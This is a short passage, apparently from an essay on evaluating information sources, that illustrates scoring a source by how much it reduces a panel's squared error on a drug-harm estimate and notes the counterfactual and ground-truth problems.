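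A scorer who wanted to reward her could measure how much she reduced the panel's squared error, which fell from 100 to 4. The same measure would penalise a columnist who persuaded the panel to raise its estimate from 20 to 30, since its squared error would rise from 100 to 400. But the scorer would have to estimate what the panel would have believed without the source, and would also need the true number of patients harmed, which for these drugs will not be known for decades.
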